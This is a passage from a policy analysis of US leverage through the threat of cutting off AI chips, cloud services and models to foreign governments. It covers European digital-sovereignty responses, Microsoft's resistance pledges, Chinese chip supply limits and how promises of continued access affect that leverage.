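Another objection is that customers may buy elsewhere if the means of control is visible. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* makes this argument about the proposed Chip Security Act, mainly by comparison with the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from or reconsidered buying the jet, partly because they worried about American control through its software. CSIS expects suppliers in countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to present themselves as more neutral, much as foreign companies marketed alternatives to the Clipper Chip in the 1990s.

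The aircraft comparison is limited because cost also influenced those governments, and because an air force that rejects the F-35 can buy a French, Swedish or jointly built European fighter. No European or Israeli company sells accelerators on a scale close to Nvidia's, so a buyer who dislikes American control over chips may complain but still buy them, at least for now. China has discouraged H20 purchases, but it is an exception because it has its own chip industry to promote.

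Cloud services are easier to replace than chips, so buyers can more easily act on their worries. A War on the Rocks article argues that the Biden administration's planned reporting rules for foreign cloud customers helped Huawei in the Gulf. Huawei had a cloud region in Riyadh and could offer a clear timetable, while American companies faced extra reviews. The article describes a tilt in purchasing decisions but no documented wave of customers switching. The evidence is modest, but it suggests that American companies can lose contracts because of uncertainty about future service, even if nobody withdraws the service.

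### What European buyers did

Governments began asking for "AI sovereignty" well before the June 2026 order, although they meant different things by it. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in February 2026 delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration defining it as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. Britain's AI minister more modestly wants the state to have enough strategic leverage to secure access to AI. CNAS thinks fears of American kill switches may be exaggerated but says verbal assurances will not calm them.

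A survey reported in TechRadar's *75% of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch* found in August 2026 that three in four European businesses feared an American cut-off as much as a ransomware attack. They may still consider a cut-off unlikely. The Future of Technology Institute, a Brussels think tank, examined national defence systems in 28 European countries and rated 23 of them at medium to high risk from a cut-off of American cloud services. According to The Brussels Times' *US tech 'kill switch' risks undermining majority of EU defence systems*, the institute considered only Austria's system fully sovereign.

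Some governments have changed what they buy. Switzerland dropped plans to use Amazon's cloud for its new electronic identity system, and the Netherlands blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, which supports the Dutch national login service. Biometric Update's *From data residency to tech sovereignty* reports that the Dutch concern was ownership and that nobody accused Kyndryl of misusing data. The European Commission's IT department awarded cloud contracts worth up to €180 million, largely to European companies, according to the Atlantic Council's *Europe must address the 'digital sovereignty triad'*. That is small for this industry, roughly what one 100-megawatt AI data centre earns in a month.

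New rules could have a larger effect. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four levels of cloud sovereignty. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that American companies could not meet the proposal's standards for sensitive government work because of the CLOUD Act. That 2018 law lets US authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction, wherever they store it. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to approve the EU proposal.

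The CLOUD Act covers access to data and does not give anyone the power to switch off a service, but a rule that favours suppliers outside American jurisdiction would reduce both risks. American companies have tried to keep these customers with "sovereign" versions of their products. Amazon, for example, has opened a cloud in Germany that it describes as physically and logically separate from its others. The Future of Technology Institute suspects that such services still depend on American technology in less obvious ways.

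Europe has not tried to leave the American system altogether. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, while Washington was still restricting the EU's access to the newest models. *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, quotes an executive at the Canadian AI developer Cohere who says governments now intend to work with American companies where they can and "build around what we can't". Burwell and Propp's *Digital sovereignty* (2026) had concluded in January that American hostility to European regulation was speeding up Europe's search for independence.

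### Microsoft's pledges in Europe

Microsoft has gone further than most suppliers in promising to resist a cut-off. In 2025 it pledged to contest any government order to suspend its European cloud operations, in court if necessary. It also promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use the code if a court required Microsoft to suspend those operations. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) reported in *One year on* that the pledge to go to court was binding in contracts with European national governments and the Commission. Microsoft had also formed a partnership with Delos Cloud, a German company, to keep services running in a crisis.

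flyingpenguin's *The Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers*, a critical blog post, calls the pledge hollow. It points out that the promise to fight suspension orders does not cover demands for customers' data. Microsoft has made a separate promise to challenge those demands, so this gap is smaller than the post suggests. A more serious weakness is that suing is different from continuing to serve. Unless a judge suspended the order, Microsoft would probably have to obey it while the case went on.

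The backup code could matter more than the lawsuit, because it could shorten the substitution time. In the earlier example, a partner that could take over in two months instead of 12 would reduce the host's expected loss from $600 million to $100 million, and the threat would fail. An American order might forbid Microsoft to help after the dispute began, so the partner would need to have trained staff and recent code in Europe beforehand. The plan covers only Microsoft's cloud software, and a partner that took over would still need new accelerators from an American designer.

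### Chinese chips and Chinese models

A host that threatens to turn to China has to consider how many chips China can supply. Just Security cites reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips in 2024. Just Security expected SMIC to make about 300,000 more in 2025, along with 100,000 of the newer 910C. Malaysia's plan for the first deployment of Huawei AI chips outside China, announced in May 2025, involved only 3,000.

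These chips are also slower than Nvidia's. CSET cites research by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek suggesting that a 910C delivers 60 percent of an H100's performance when answering requests. An Nvidia B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's TPP, the measure of computing power in American export rules. If performance rose in proportion, replacing A's 35,000 accelerators, assuming they were B200s, would take

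35,000 × (36,000 / 15,832) / 0.6 ≈ 133,000

of the Huawei chips, which is more than the whole expected output of that model in 2025. TPP is only a rough guide to performance in use, but the shortage is too large for a better measure to remove it.

Supply has not caught up since then. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's AI chip production was 1 to 4 percent of American production in 2025 and would be only 1 to 2 percent in 2026. Chinese companies also want most of those chips for their own use. Beijing could still choose to supply one or two friendly governments for political reasons, so a small host could make this threat more credibly than one that wants hundreds of thousands of chips.

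Chinese AI models are much easier to obtain, because many are open-weight, so anyone can download them. A host that used one would lose little if an American developer closed its account. But *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, an analysis of the region's AI strategies, warns that Chinese models create dependence too, because switching becomes expensive once a government has built public services around a model or trained it on local data.

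China may also restrict access to its models. CNAS reports that Beijing has announced draft export controls that could end its long support for open-weight releases. A host would keep the models it had already downloaded but might not get new ones, like a cluster that keeps its installed drivers after being cut off from updates. CNAS recommends that the United States offer open-weight models to countries that insist on local control. American companies would then keep those customers but have no model service to withdraw from them.

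### A promise never to cut service

After the June order, partner governments wanted a promise that it would not be repeated. India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, met American officials in Washington later that month. According to Hindustan Times' *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access*, Krishnan said they had assured India that access to technology "once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added that India would have to wait and see. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state at the meeting, was more guarded in public and spoke of a "gradual measured approach" to releasing the models.

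Financial Express' *Pax Silica Summit* reports a narrower version of the promise, in which Krishnan said access would not be an issue "for trusted partners". This version would preserve the threat, because Washington could stop trusting a partner, whereas a promise never to cut anyone off would, if hosts believed it, make *p* zero and leave the threat with no force. Within days Washington lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models, but Ya Libnan notes that the Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose them.

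A conditional promise can even increase leverage if the conditions are clear. In the earlier example, the host saw a 50 percent chance of a cut-off after defiance and a 30 percent chance after compliance. If a believable promise reduced the chance after compliance to 5 percent, the gap would grow from 20 to 45 percentage points. With a 12-month substitution time, the expected cost of defiance would rise from $240 million to $540 million, and the host would give way. "Trusted partner" is too vague to do this, since a host cannot tell what would make it lose that status. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that partners should help set the standards so that nobody simply imposes them.

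Advance notice would also reassure hosts, but it would weaken the exporter's leverage. If Washington promised six months' warning and the host used all of it to prepare, a 12-month substitution time would fall to six. With the original *p* of 0.5, the expected loss would be $300 million, the same as the host's gain from defiance, so the threat would no longer be enough.

Washington could instead promise to leave existing services alone but keep the right to refuse new chips, a threat that grows stronger as installed chips age. It would give up almost nothing at A and the ability to cause a few months of disruption at B. Buyers would have less reason to avoid American operators. The main loss would be a quick way to stop a dangerous training job at a site with an American operator. Washington would probably want an exception for such an emergency, and the host would want to know who would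 decide what counts as one.
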